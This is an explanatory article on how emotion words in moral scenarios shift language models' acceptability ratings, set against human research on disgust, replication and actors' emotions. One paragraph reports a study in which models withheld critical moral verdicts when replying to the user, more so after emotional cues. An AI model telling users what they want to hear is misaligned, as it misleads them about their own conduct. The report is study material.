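# Testing language models' moral judgment against human findings that may not replicate

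## What does it mean to compare a model's moral judgment with people's?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. Researchers study its moral judgment much as psychologists study people's. They describe an act in a sentence or two, ask how acceptable it is, and record a rating. A rating of 3 out of 7 means little on its own, so they compare it with people's ratings. Where the two differ, some authors call the difference an "alignment gap" and take it to be a fault in the model. The term comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

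In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had seven language models rate short moral scenarios with and without added emotion words. Ratings generally fell when the added word was "disgust". Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, lowered its ratings of one set of unreasonable claims by an average of 1.38 points on a scale of 1 to 7.

The same Llama ratings can look human or not, depending on which evidence about people they are compared with. In 2005 Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised volunteers to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, and the volunteers then judged wrongdoing more harshly in stories that contained it. Llama's behaviour looks human compared with that result. But Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 experiments on disgust and found only a small effect, which disappeared once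 they corrected for unpublished studies. If their finding is the benchmark, Llama's drop of more than a point looks like an overreaction. Saim and Jiang recruited four annotators of their own, found that disgust did not shift their judgments in a consistent direction, and concluded that there was an alignment gap.

### Three standards

An evaluator can compare a model's ratings with newly collected human ratings, with a published effect, or with a norm that does not depend on what people do.

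The most direct comparison uses new ratings from people who judge the same scenarios as the model, on the same scale. With these ratings as the human baseline, the evaluator can measure how much the model differs from these people on these scenarios. How far the result generalizes to other people depends on how many took part and who they were. The comparison cannot establish whether the people or the model judged better.

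Instead of recruiting participants, an evaluator can take a published psychology finding and check whether the model's ratings move the same way. The published work can have far larger samples and more careful experiments than most evaluators could manage. But if the original result was a fluke, a model that fails to reproduce it may resemble people more closely than one that succeeds. Saim and Jiang also run this type of check, using a theory that a judgment should follow an emotion's valence, meaning whether the emotion is positive or negative. For Qwen-3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the result conflicted with the comparison against the four annotators. Qwen-3-8B fitted the theory best of the seven models, with 79% of scenarios moving as predicted, but it was furthest from the annotators because its average shifts were the largest.

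A model's moral judgments can also be compared with a norm, which people may violate too. One candidate norm is that two descriptions deserve the same rating if they differ only in a morally irrelevant detail. *Emotion and Rationality*, Pham's review of the psychological evidence, gives a reason to take this norm seriously. It reports that people often attribute a passing emotional state to whatever they are considering, and that the state then distorts their beliefs. If so, the influence of an unrelated emotion is an error even when everyone shows it. This comparison can show that a model errs by a stated rule, but not that it differs from people. Anyone who uses the rule also has to argue for it, including the premise that the detail is morally irrelevant.

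Saim and Jiang come close to this standard with ETHICS, a set of test scenarios with fixed answers. In one claim, the speaker may expect dinner from a boyfriend because it is their anniversary. In a matching claim, the reason is that the speaker cheated on him. If a model ranks the second claim above the first after someone adds an emotion word, it is wrong according to the answer key, whatever the four annotators think. But the key records the verdicts of human observers, so it is only partly independent of human judgment.

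### Whose emotion?

"Disgust affects moral judgment" can mean several things, depending on who feels the disgust and why. Suppose a cook drops a steak on the floor, wipes it and serves it to a customer, and a reader, Nina, has to decide how wrong this was.

- **Incidental emotion.** Nina reads the story beside an overflowing bin, and the smell disgusts her. Her disgust has nothing to do with the cook.
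- **Integral emotion.** Nina reads it in a clean room, and the thought of the steak on the greasy floor turns her stomach. She feels disgust because of the act she is judging.
- **Actor's emotion.** The story now begins "Feeling disgust, the cook wiped the steak". Nina may feel nothing at all. The disgust belongs to the cook, and it gives her a clue about him: perhaps he knows that he is doing wrong.

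Experimenters favour incidental emotion because it separates cause from effect. If Nina condemns the cook and also feels sick at the thought of the steak, either reaction might have caused the other. But the cook's conduct cannot have caused the smell of the bin, so if readers beside the bin give harsher ratings than readers elsewhere, something about sitting there must be responsible. Landy and Goodwin argue that disgust suits this design better than anger, because rotting food can disgust a person without anyone having broken a moral rule, whereas anger usually presupposes an offence.

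Inducing an incidental emotion, one unrelated to the case being judged, makes an experiment less like ordinary moral life. Strohminger (2017), in *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, gives the example of eating a bad egg salad sandwich before entering a courtroom, and warns against treating incidental emotion as a stand-in for integral emotion, which the case itself provokes. An emotion that an experimenter induces is already present when the participant learns the facts, and it may change which facts stand out. An integral emotion can begin only after the person judging knows some of the facts. Saim and Jiang's scenarios differ from both because their emotion words describe the narrator, who performs the act being judged.

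### Reading a published effect

Psychologists usually report the strength of such an influence as an effect size d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. Suppose that 100 people rate the wrongness of the cook's conduct beside the bin and 100 others do so in a clean room. The means are 5.3 and 5.0 on a 7-point scale, and the standard deviation in each room is 1.5. Then

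$$d = \frac{5.3 - 5.0}{1.5} = 0.2.$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the effect is 0.2, the ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each room, the person beside the bin gives the harsher rating about 56 times in 100. Landy and Goodwin's uncorrected estimate for incidental disgust is 0.11, which would be about a sixth of a point on this scale.

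Studies of language models more often report a shift, which is the rating of a scenario with an emotion added minus the rating of the same scenario without it, in scale points. A shift is not interchangeable with a d, because d also depends on the standard deviation. A one-point difference between means is a d of 0.67 if the standard deviation is 1.5, and 0.4 if it is 2.5.

With 100 people in each room, the 95% confidence interval for the d of 0.2 is wide, running from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so the result is consistent with the bin having no effect. This is why it helps to run a direct replication, a new study that repeats an earlier one's method as closely as possible, preferably with many more people. Landy and Goodwin cite a direct replication of an experiment on hand-washing after disgust. It had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but found no effect.

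Reading more of the literature does not necessarily help, because studies with positive results are published more often than those without, a pattern known as publication bias. If twenty teams test an effect that does not exist, about one of them will get a positive result by chance at the usual 5% threshold. If only that team publishes, the literature will consist of a single study supporting the effect. Among the disgust experiments that Landy and Goodwin collected, the published ones had an average effect size (d) of 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03.

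Even an unbiased average can mislead an evaluator if the true effect varies between studies, populations or materials, which is called heterogeneity. An average of 0.2 could mean that the effect is 0.2 everywhere, or that it is 0.4 for foul smells and zero for unpleasant pictures. Someone who tests a model with written scenarios needs to know which is true, and whether either kind of material resembles the test.

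### Why emotion might sway a moral judgment

Three theories stand behind the expectation that emotion matters, and they do not predict quite the same thing.

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, begins with a story about a brother and sister who decide to have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people who hear the story immediately call the act wrong, then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, remember the contraception, and still call it wrong after they run out of reasons. Haidt's social intuitionist model explains this by proposing that a quick, automatic intuition, often including a flash of feeling, produces the judgment, and that reasoning follows, mainly to justify the judgment to other people. Reasoning can also change a person's own mind, but Haidt thinks this happens less often. If a flash of revulsion can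 determine a judgment, revulsion from another source might also influence it, and the hypnosis experiment tested this idea. Haidt stresses that the model describes how people judge, not how they should. Evidence for it would therefore not settle whether a language model should judge that way.

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory gives emotion a more limited role. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. Most people would throw a switch to divert it onto a track where it kills one, but most would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, though the number of deaths is the same. Greene argues that in the footbridge case, a reasoned wish to save the most lives conflicts with an emotional aversion to harming someone directly. *Emotion and moral judgment* (Avramova and Inbar, 2013) reviews the evidence for this theory. Brain regions associated with emotion are especially active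 when people consider the footbridge case. Patients with damage to such regions are more willing to push, as are healthy people who have just watched an amusing video. The paper also notes two reasons for doubt. The damaged regions are also involved in planning and understanding other minds. And elevation, another positive emotion, makes people less willing to push, which is hard to explain if the amusing video worked simply by dispelling negative feeling.

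*Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) offers a mechanism that is not specific to morality. On this view, also known as affect-as-information, people treat their moods, emotions and bodily sensations as evidence about whatever they are judging. Nina feels bad while thinking about the cook and concludes that the cook did something bad. The inference goes wrong when the feeling comes from the bin. Schwarz and Clore recount that one question behind their 1983 experiment, in which people recalled a happy or a sad event, was whether such influences work only when people are unaware of their source. If so, Nina should discount her disgust as soon as she notices the bin.

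If disgust affects moral judgment only when people don't realize where it came from, a null result may just mean that the source was too obvious. The experimenters in one pilot study suggested this after people who had put their arms into a slimy substance judged no more harshly than anyone else. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test, and Landy and Goodwin point to a result that fits the explanation badly. One of the largest effects in their collection came from people who had just swallowed a bitter drink and almost certainly knew what had disgusted them.

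All three theories are about human judges and their feelings. Saim and Jiang extend them to language models by suggesting that a model may have learned to associate emotion words with verdicts, without feeling anything, because people wrote its training text and their judgments were full of feeling. This conjecture is about word patterns, and it could be true even if incidental disgust had no effect on people.

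### Three claims about disgust

In *On Disgust and Moral Judgment*, Pizarro, Inbar and Helion (2011) separated three claims in the research on disgust that are easy to confuse. They remarked that the most interesting of the three has the least evidence.

The elicitation claim is that wrongdoing causes disgust. People report disgust at many immoral acts, and their faces show it when another player offers them an unfair share of money in a bargaining game. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, pooled 78 studies and found a medium effect of 0.55, measured in g, which is similar to d. But many of the immoral acts in these studies are also physically revolting, and some researchers think that a disgusted face is a deliberate signal of disapproval. Still, the elicitation claim is the least controversial of the three.

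According to the amplification claim, incidental disgust makes wrong acts seem more wrong. Pooled estimates of this effect conflict. Landy and Goodwin's estimate of 0.11 fell to −0.01 after they corrected for publication bias, while Salvo and colleagues estimated 0.40 overall and 0.30 for temporary disgust alone. *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), a primer for researchers, still describes the role of disgust as debated. Pizarro and colleagues add that the effect, if real, may have little to do with morality. Disgusted people might also give lower ratings for job performance or good looks, and an experiment that measures only judgments of moral violations could not show whether they do.

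The strongest claim is moralisation, the idea that disgust can make a neutral act seem wrong. In the hypnosis experiment, some volunteers condemned a student representative who had only chosen discussion topics for meetings. Landy and Goodwin found an average d of 0.21 across 13 studies of neutral acts, but advised caution because there were so few studies. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two later experiments, with 87 and 510 participants, whose results favoured no effect on judgments of either neutral or wrong acts. Pizarro and colleagues also object that most people find it disgusting to eat pig brains or to pick one's nose in private, but think neither is immoral, so disgust alone cannot be enough to make an act seem wrong.

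The claims support different tests of a model. Even good evidence for elicitation gives no standard for a model's ratings, because elicitation concerns what people feel after they have judged. Amplification predicts harsher ratings of theft and no change for bad dancing, while moralisation predicts a change for the dancing too. Many of Saim and Jiang's scenarios fall between theft and bad dancing. In one, the narrator buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. Some people consider this wrong and others consider it nobody's business, so a lower rating could be evidence of either amplification or moralisation.

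## What did the 2026 study of emotion in language models find?

Saim and Jiang tested whether a language model rates an act differently when the description names an emotion the person acting feels. Their paper appeared in July 2026 in the *Findings* volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. In four of the seven models, positive emotions raised the average rating and negative emotions lowered it. The other three models showed at most one of these effects. The four human annotators gave slightly higher ratings on average with either kind of emotion. Saim and Jiang call this contrast between the models and the annotators the "alignment gap".

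### Materials and method

Saim and Jiang took most of their material from Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday social situations with crowd workers' judgments about them. They used 4,678 contested situations, where people do not share a firm norm. They added 1,008 cases from the Justice part of ETHICS, in which someone claims to deserve or be entitled to something.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the emotional versions. For each situation, it picked one of six positive emotions (relief, gratitude, pride, compassion, joy and love) and one of six negative emotions (remorse, anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear and sadness). It then added each emotion using one of four sentence templates, which for anger begin "Feeling anger", "Out of anger", "In my anger" and "Angrily", followed by the original situation unchanged. The instructions prohibited explaining the emotion, for example with a "because"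 clause. The narrator who buys a puppy from a breeder might do so "out of compassion" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other.

Seven models, including GPT-5.1 itself, rated the original and both emotional versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

GPT-5.1 was told to choose emotions that were plausible for the narrator and made a strong moral contrast, which favours large differences between the two versions. Choosing emotions this way also makes them harder to compare, because remorse will tend to appear where the narrator has something to regret. Saim and Jiang write that they used each emotion uniformly to prevent selection bias, but even if each emotion appeared equally often, remorse and anger would still appear in different kinds of situation.

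### How far the ratings moved

These are the mean shifts on the contested situations. The last column subtracts the negative shift from the positive one, which should largely cancel out any effect of adding a phrase regardless of its emotional content.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 |
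| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

Negative emotions slightly raised the average for Qwen-3-30B and OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS-20B, and positive emotions slightly lowered it for Google's Gemini-3-Flash. Even the small averages are unlikely to be due to chance, because with 4,678 situations the 95% margin of error on each is less than 0.07 points.

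The averages don't show how much the ratings of individual situations moved. Under negative emotions, Llama-3.1-8B's shifts had a standard deviation of 2.29 points, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.1, and more than 20% of Llama-3.1-8B's shifts were three points or more. Most models' shifts clustered around several values instead of forming a single bell curve. Saim and Jiang suggest that an emotion interacts with the details of a situation and changes the judgment in discrete steps, though whole-point ratings can also produce clusters.

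The researchers also conclude that more capable models are less susceptible to emotion. The table broadly supports this, since ratings shifted most in the two models with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and least in the two leading commercial models. But only the Llama and Qwen families can be compared across sizes, and Qwen does not always fit the pattern. In a separate test on situations where people largely agree about the norm, positive emotions raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by 1.13 points and those of the smaller Qwen-3-8B by 0.97.

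That separate test also checked whether emotions matter only in borderline cases, where a small push can change the answer. The shifts persisted even when the norm was clear. Llama-3.1-8B moved by +1.18 and −0.87, more than on the contested situations, though Qwen-3-8B's negative shift shrank from −1.15 to −0.64.

### Remorse and relief

Some emotions shifted acceptability ratings in the opposite direction to their valence. Remorse raised them despite being unpleasant, while relief often lowered them, as did pride and joy in some models. Saim and Jiang propose that remorse shows that the narrator acknowledges having done wrong, which people tend to forgive, and that relief suggests the narrator expected trouble and so knew the act was wrong. These are reasonable inferences from a person's feelings and need not involve any bias in the judge.

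When Saim and Jiang recomputed the means without the two exceptions, relief and remorse, all seven models fitted the valence pattern, two of them only just. Qwen-3-30B's negative shift went from +0.15 to −0.38, GPT-OSS-20B's negative shift from +0.12 to −0.04, and Gemini-3-Flash's positive shift from −0.12 to +0.01. Saim and Jiang present this as evidence that the pattern is robust. But it also means the sign of a model's average response to "negative emotion" can depend on a single word in a list of six. A list with guilt and shame in place of anger and disgust might have produced a different result.

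Remorse had a less consistent effect on the ETHICS claims. When the narrator felt remorse, most models' ratings of unreasonable claims stayed about the same or fell slightly, while GPT-OSS-20B's rose by 1.70 points. Compassion, the emotion with the largest positive effect overall, raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings of unreasonable claims by 1.47 points and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 1.48.

### Collapse and flip

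A model could lower all its ratings by a point and still put every act in the right order. To see whether emotions blur the line between good and bad claims, Saim and Jiang used the structure of ETHICS, where claims come in groups of four close variants, two that the answer key labels reasonable and two that it labels unreasonable. For each group they computed a gap,

$$G_c = \bar{s}_1^{(c)} - \bar{s}_0^{(c)},$$

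where $\bar{s}_1$ is the mean rating of the reasonable claims, $\bar{s}_0$ is the mean rating of the unreasonable ones, and $c$ is the condition: original, positive or negative. A group collapses if the emotion makes the gap smaller in size,

$$|G_c| < |G_{\text{orig}}|,$$

and it flips if the gap changes sign,

$$\operatorname{sign}(G_c) \neq \operatorname{sign}(G_{\text{orig}}), \qquad G_{\text{orig}} \neq 0.$$

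In the paper's example, the reasonable claims average 5.5 and the unreasonable ones 3.0, a gap of +2.5. After a negative emotion, the averages are 4.0 and 4.5, a gap of −0.5. The gap is smaller and has the opposite sign, so the group has both collapsed and flipped.

| Model | Flip, positive / negative | Collapse, positive / negative | Mean shift, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% / 20% | 37% / 51% | +0.76 / −1.30 |
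| Qwen-3-8B | 18% / 19% | 52% / 40% | +0.90 / −1.09 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14% / 16% | 36% / 42% | +0.74 / −0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% / 7% | 26% / 50% | +0.15 / −0.42 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3% / 4% | 18% / 58% | −0.06 / −0.44 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 3% / 4% | 26% / 44% | +0.79 / −0.10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4% / 3% | 18% / 30% | +0.22 / −0.29 |

"Collapse" is a strong word for this measure, which counts any narrowing of a gap, even from 2.5 to 2.0. Random variation in the ratings alone would narrow some gaps and widen others, so a collapse rate of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how many gaps widened, or how many narrow when a model rates the same claims twice. The results table has neither figure.

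A model's collapse rate can differ greatly from its results on the other measures. Under negative emotions, Gemini-3-Flash had the highest collapse rate of any model, 58%, but flipped only 4% of groups. One likely reason is that negative emotions generally lowered ratings of reasonable claims more than ratings of unreasonable ones, which had less room to fall because they were already nearer the bottom of the scale. This narrows the gap between the two ratings without reversing their order.

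A flip is a more serious failure because the model now prefers the claims labeled unreasonable in the key. The abstract reports reversals in "up to 20% of cases", which is the figure for Llama-3.1-8B under negative emotions. Four of the seven models flipped 7% of groups or fewer in both conditions. The formula may also overcount flips slightly, because a group whose gap shrinks to an exact tie counts as a flip under the usual convention that the sign of zero is zero.

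The annotators rated only Social-Chem-101 situations, so the flip rates have no human baseline to show how often people would make the same errors.

### The four annotators

To compare the models with people, Saim and Jiang randomly selected 100 of the Social-Chem-101 situations. Four annotators each rated three versions of every situation on the same scale the models used, for 1,200 ratings in total. The shifts in the last two columns are calculated from the means.

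| Annotator | Original | Positive | Negative | Shift, positive | Shift, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | 4.10 | 3.53 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 4.02 | 3.86 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 4.07 | 4.02 | 4.15 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 3.87 | 3.95 | 4.72 | +0.08 | +0.85 |
| Mean | 3.82 | 4.02 | 4.07 | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Only annotator 1 followed the valence pattern. Saim and Jiang take the average rise under negative emotions as a hint that people treat such an emotion as context, perhaps as a partial excuse, while models count it against the narrator. They conclude that humans do not show the models' systematic shifts and that this vulnerability is an important gap for developers to address.

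Most of the rise comes from annotator 4, without whom the mean negative shift is +0.04. With only four annotators, any average is very uncertain. The table is better evidence that these four people disagreed with one another than that people in general respond in a particular way.

Remorse complicates the contrast further, because it raised acceptability for all four annotators, as it did for the models. The paper gives the models' means without remorse, but not the annotators'. Dropping remorse lowered the models' shifts for negative emotions by 0.16 to 0.53 points. If it lowered the annotators' +0.25 by a similar amount, their shift would be between +0.09 and −0.28, and the claim that people do not mark the narrator down for negative emotions would look much weaker.

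The results for other emotions vary more. Anger changed the annotators' average ratings by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, and sadness by between about zero and +2.0. Compassion raised every annotator's average, by between 0.3 and 1.9 points. There were 100 situations and six emotions of each valence, so each average rests on about 17 ratings per person if GPT-5.1 spread its choices evenly. Some of the variation is therefore probably noise.

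The size of the gap also varies widely by model. Subtracting the annotators' negative shift from their positive one gives −0.05, compared with 0.05 for Gemini-3-Flash, 0.36 for GPT-5.1 and 2.36 for Qwen-3-8B. These figures support a large difference between the annotators and the smallest models, but not between people and language models in general. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's steadiness reflects robustness or insensitivity to emotional details that matter.

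The paper describes the annotators' task and scale but gives little information about who they were, how the researchers found them or what instructions they received. ACL, the association that published the paper, has a checklist that asks authors to report annotators' full instructions, recruitment, payment, consent and demographics, though authors may answer "no" if they justify it. The completed checklist for this paper is a separate file and may contain some of these details. They affect how much the comparison is worth, because members of the research group who had guessed the hypothesis would be a different baseline from strangers who had not.

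### What the models saw

The main text and the appendix describe the rating procedure differently. In the main text, Saim and Jiang write that the models rated each situation independently. According to the appendix, the prompt contained all three versions of a situation. The instructions were to rate each version independently, but also to write a sentence comparing the emotional version with the original and to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". The two accounts are compatible if "independently" in the main text means only that each situation had its own prompt.

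This prompt could produce shifts by itself. It shows the versions side by side, which makes it easy to see that only the emotion word differs, and asking how much acceptability changes implies that it should change. Psychologists worry about the same problem with human volunteers, who may give the result they think the experimenter wants. A model whose answer shifted by a point here might shift much less if it received each version in a separate prompt that didn't mention emotion. That experiment would be easy to run and would show how much of the effect comes from the emotion word and how much from the question.

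The human annotators also rated all three versions, but it is unclear whether they saw them together or were told to consider the change. If only the models were told to do so, the difference in instructions may explain part of the alignment gap.

### Related studies

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a reply to the paper, a replication or a retest on newer models. The version in the proceedings has the same abstract as the preprint. Two other studies from 2026 are relevant to the paper's findings, but neither repeats its design.

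In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) varied the emotional state of the user instead of a character in a story. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model judged a post as if a third party had written it, then replied to it as if the user had. The models withheld between 27.7% and 46.3% of their critical verdicts when they replied to the user. A note that the user had recently been lonely raised that rate by 12.9 percentage points on average, and a note about joy raised it by 7.8. Negative emotion made these models more lenient, the opposite of the usual direction in Saim and Jiang's results. Li and colleagues compared each model with its own third-party judgments instead of a human baseline, because models and people disagree about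 morality for many reasons and a difference between them could reflect any of those reasons.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) is the closer parallel. It put a short, unrelated narrative before each moral question. A negative narrative might describe a foul smell, and a positive one a pleasant picnic. The study also included neutral narratives, such as getting ready for work, a control that Saim and Jiang's three versions lack. In a test on 500 everyday acts, negative narratives made Qwen3-4B more likely to answer "It's wrong", by an average of more than 20% compared with no narrative and more than 15% compared with a neutral one. Part of the first difference may therefore have come from adding any narrative. GPT-4.1, the largest model tested, showed no significant change, which is consistent with the steady results for GPT-5.1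 and Gemini-3-Flash. However, when Shaw and colleagues compared models of different sizes within a family, they found no consistent trend with size.

Like Saim and Jiang, Shaw and colleagues found that negative emotion made small models judge other people's conduct more harshly. Shaw and colleagues say this mirrors human psychology, citing a 2011 study that linked disgust to disapproval of gay marriage. Saim and Jiang instead say it departs from how people judge, based on evidence from four annotators.

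## Is an emotion in the story the same as an emotion in the judge?

One of the rewritten scenarios in Saim and Jiang's test begins "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". The added words suggest to the judge that the buyer has few qualms about passing over the dogs in the shelter, whereas a foul smell in the judge's room would provide no information about the buyer.

The human counterpart of this test is therefore research in which onlookers judge a person who acts and shows remorse, pleasure or anger. Experiments with smells and other sources of incidental emotion belong to a different line of research.

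Saim and Jiang say that the narrators in their scenarios express emotions that are not directly tied to the act, but some of their sentence templates do tie the emotion to the act. "Out of anger," for example, gives the narrator a motive. Their main prediction comes from affect-as-information theory, which concerns judges' own feelings, but they explain remorse and the other exceptions by what the emotion reveals about the narrator. Pride or joy about questionable conduct, for instance, may look callous. If the models draw such inferences, a sensible reading of remorse counts as a failure in the score for fitting the theory.

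### How an actor's feelings change people's judgments

The closest human experiment is in Ames and Johar's *I'll Know What You're Like When I See How You Feel* (2009). They gave 91 people short illustrated stories about someone who helped or harmed another person. In one story a manager, Tina, knocks a cup of coffee onto her assistant. Depending on the version, Tina then grimaces and looks down, smiles and nods, or shows no particular emotion. Readers rated the intentions and character of the person in each story on 7-point scales.

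A smile had opposite effects depending on the act. It made a better impression than a grimace when the person had helped someone (d = 0.89) and a worse one when the person had done harm (d = 0.51). The result for harm is less secure because it just misses significance at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. A grimace did clearly soften the impression of a harm-doer compared with a neutral face (d = 0.60). Inferred intentions statistically accounted for most of the link between the emotion and the impression, as one would expect if readers took the smile to mean that Tina didn't care about the assistant.

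In a second experiment, Ames and Johar showed 145 people five episodes in a row. After one episode, readers rated a cheerful helper at 5.37 and an equally helpful but neutral one at 4.73. After five episodes, the ratings were 6.06 and 6.12. A person's feelings seem to matter most when readers have little else to go on, as in a one-sentence scenario.

Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer (2024), in *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?*, found the same reversal in a much larger sample. They ran four preregistered experiments with 2,039 people in total. In the first, 986 Polish students read about someone who had been betrayed by a romantic partner, either took revenge or did not, and felt either good or bad afterwards. Students condemned the character's behaviour more if the character felt good rather than bad about taking revenge, but less if the character felt good about holding back. Each difference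 is about d = 0.35, assuming the four groups were equal in size.

Averaged over both kinds of behaviour, condemnation was 2.91 with pleasure and 2.96 with displeasure, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that people ignore an actor's pleasure. Saim and Jiang's comparison with their four annotators also averages over situations in which the narrator's conduct ranges from defensible to bad, so a small average shift among people could hide sizeable shifts in opposite directions. To check, an evaluator would have to group the situations by how acceptable people found the original act.

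Gromet, Goodwin and Goodman report in *Pleasure From Another's Pain* that people judge an onlooker who enjoys another person's serious suffering to be immoral and even evil. People judge someone who caused the harm the same way for enjoying it, and sometimes for being indifferent to it.

The evidence that remorse reduces punishment is less consistent than its reputation suggests. *Effective connectivity and criminal sentencing decisions* had laypeople and legal experts set punishments in five fictional murder cases. Every participant reduced the sentence for a remorseful defendant and increased it for a remorseless one. But everyone judged both defendants, so they could easily see the contrast. In *How bodily expressions of emotion after norm violation influence perceivers' moral judgments*, with more than 900 people, the emotion a rule-breaker displayed had no significant effect on how much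 observers wanted to punish, though it did affect how willing they were to cooperate with the rule-breaker.

Some of this disagreement may come from differences in how experimenters portray remorse. The remorseful offender in *Remorse for discrimination* (2025) accepts responsibility, expresses regret and wishes for social cohesion, while the remorseless one deflects responsibility and offers justifications, so the two differ in much more than a feeling. Saim and Jiang's "Feeling remorse" only names the emotion, and they compare it with a version that leaves the narrator's feelings open. The effects of full apologies are probably too large to use as a standard for such a small change.

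Valence is also a poor guide for anger. *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise* (Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey, 2003) compared deliberate acts with impulsive ones in three experiments. People blamed an actor less for a bad act that came from an uncontrollable impulse, such as a burst of anger at a provocation, but they did not praise impulsive good acts less. The results best support the explanation that people assume an actor would disown a bad impulse and endorse a good one. So "In my anger" might reasonably raise the rating of a bad act, although anger is a negative emotion.

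### When the actor is disgusting

Disgust can also enter a story as a reaction that the actor provokes. In *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, Laurent and Li (2024) told 275 people about John, who snacks on either chips or dead skin from his feet while watching television. John then either shoplifts or masturbates in a shop's toilet. Readers rated John's character as more immoral when he ate skin (4.59 against 3.72 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.51), but they did not judge the shoplifting or masturbation to be significantly worse or more deserving of punishment.

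A second experiment, with 238 students, compared a man who enjoys the smell of faeces with one who has odd but clean habits. The disgusting man again seemed more immoral than the odd man after a bad act (d = 0.35), and he seemed less moral after buying dinner for a penniless stranger (d = 0.43). Ratings of the acts again did not differ significantly. The students reported feeling equally disgusted whichever man had misbehaved, which suggests that their own disgust did not explain these differences. This is weak evidence, though, because they reported their disgust only after reading about both men. Laurent and Li had not preregistered these experiments.

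This result makes the question's wording important. A model that rates a disgusting man's character lower after he shoplifts would match these readers, but one that rates the shoplifting itself lower would go further than they did. People do not fully separate character from act, though. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* found that people blamed a bad person slightly more than a good person for the same choice.

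### Why feelings can be evidence

Suppose that one manager in ten who knocks coffee over an assistant does it on purpose, and that a smile is ten times as likely after a deliberate spill as after an accident. By Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate}\mid\text{smile})}{P(\text{accident}\mid\text{smile})} = \frac{P(\text{smile}\mid\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{smile}\mid\text{accident})} \times \frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{accident})} = 10 \times \frac{1}{9}.$$

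The smile raises the probability that Tina meant it from 10% to about 53%. Anyone who thinks deliberate harm is worse than accidental harm should therefore judge Tina more harshly. A smell in the reader's room is equally likely whether or not Tina meant it, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the probability.

How far a character's feeling justifies a shift in judgment depends on what the feeling is evidence of. *Assigning Punishment* distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate influences on blame. Motive is a legitimate influence, because a driver who runs a red light to get someone to hospital deserves less blame for causing harm than one who does it to show off. The actor's general character is a more doubtful influence, and race and religion are illegitimate ones. An emotion word can be evidence of motive or character. "Out of compassion" gives a motive, while "Feeling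 joy" may reveal more about the buyer's character than about whether buying the puppy is acceptable.

Some psychologists think ordinary moral judgment is largely about people. In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier criticize theories in philosophy and psychology for concentrating almost exclusively on whether acts are permissible. If they are right, many human raters' opinions of the narrator will affect how they rate the act, regardless of the instructions.

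In other cases, the actor's feelings should make no difference. A claim to an anniversary dinner doesn't become unreasonable because the speaker feels sad. In Saim and Jiang's test, an emotion word sometimes reversed a model's ranking of such claims, and an inference about the speaker's character is a weak justification for that reversal.

Human readers do not entirely separate a character's emotions from their own. *Emotion in Stories* recorded activity in the muscle that draws readers' eyebrows together, which rose within a second of a character doing something immoral. Readers also use their own feelings to guess at an actor's. According to PsyPost's *Anticipated emotions shape moral praise and character judgments of helpers*, people who expected to feel more distress in a helper's place attributed more emotion to the helper, and then gave more praise. Rewriting a story can therefore change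 both what readers feel and what they know about the actor. Researchers can at least measure the two separately in human readers.

### Giving the emotion to the model

To imitate the foul-smelling room, an experimenter would have to keep the story the same and change something about the model. The simplest way is to tell the model what it feels. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which prompts such as "you are angry" changed models' behaviour. A model can follow that prompt as an actor follows a script, so the result shows what the model has learned about angry people. Similarly, if an experimenter asked calm volunteers to answer as an angry person would, their answers would reveal their beliefs about anger, which could be wrong.

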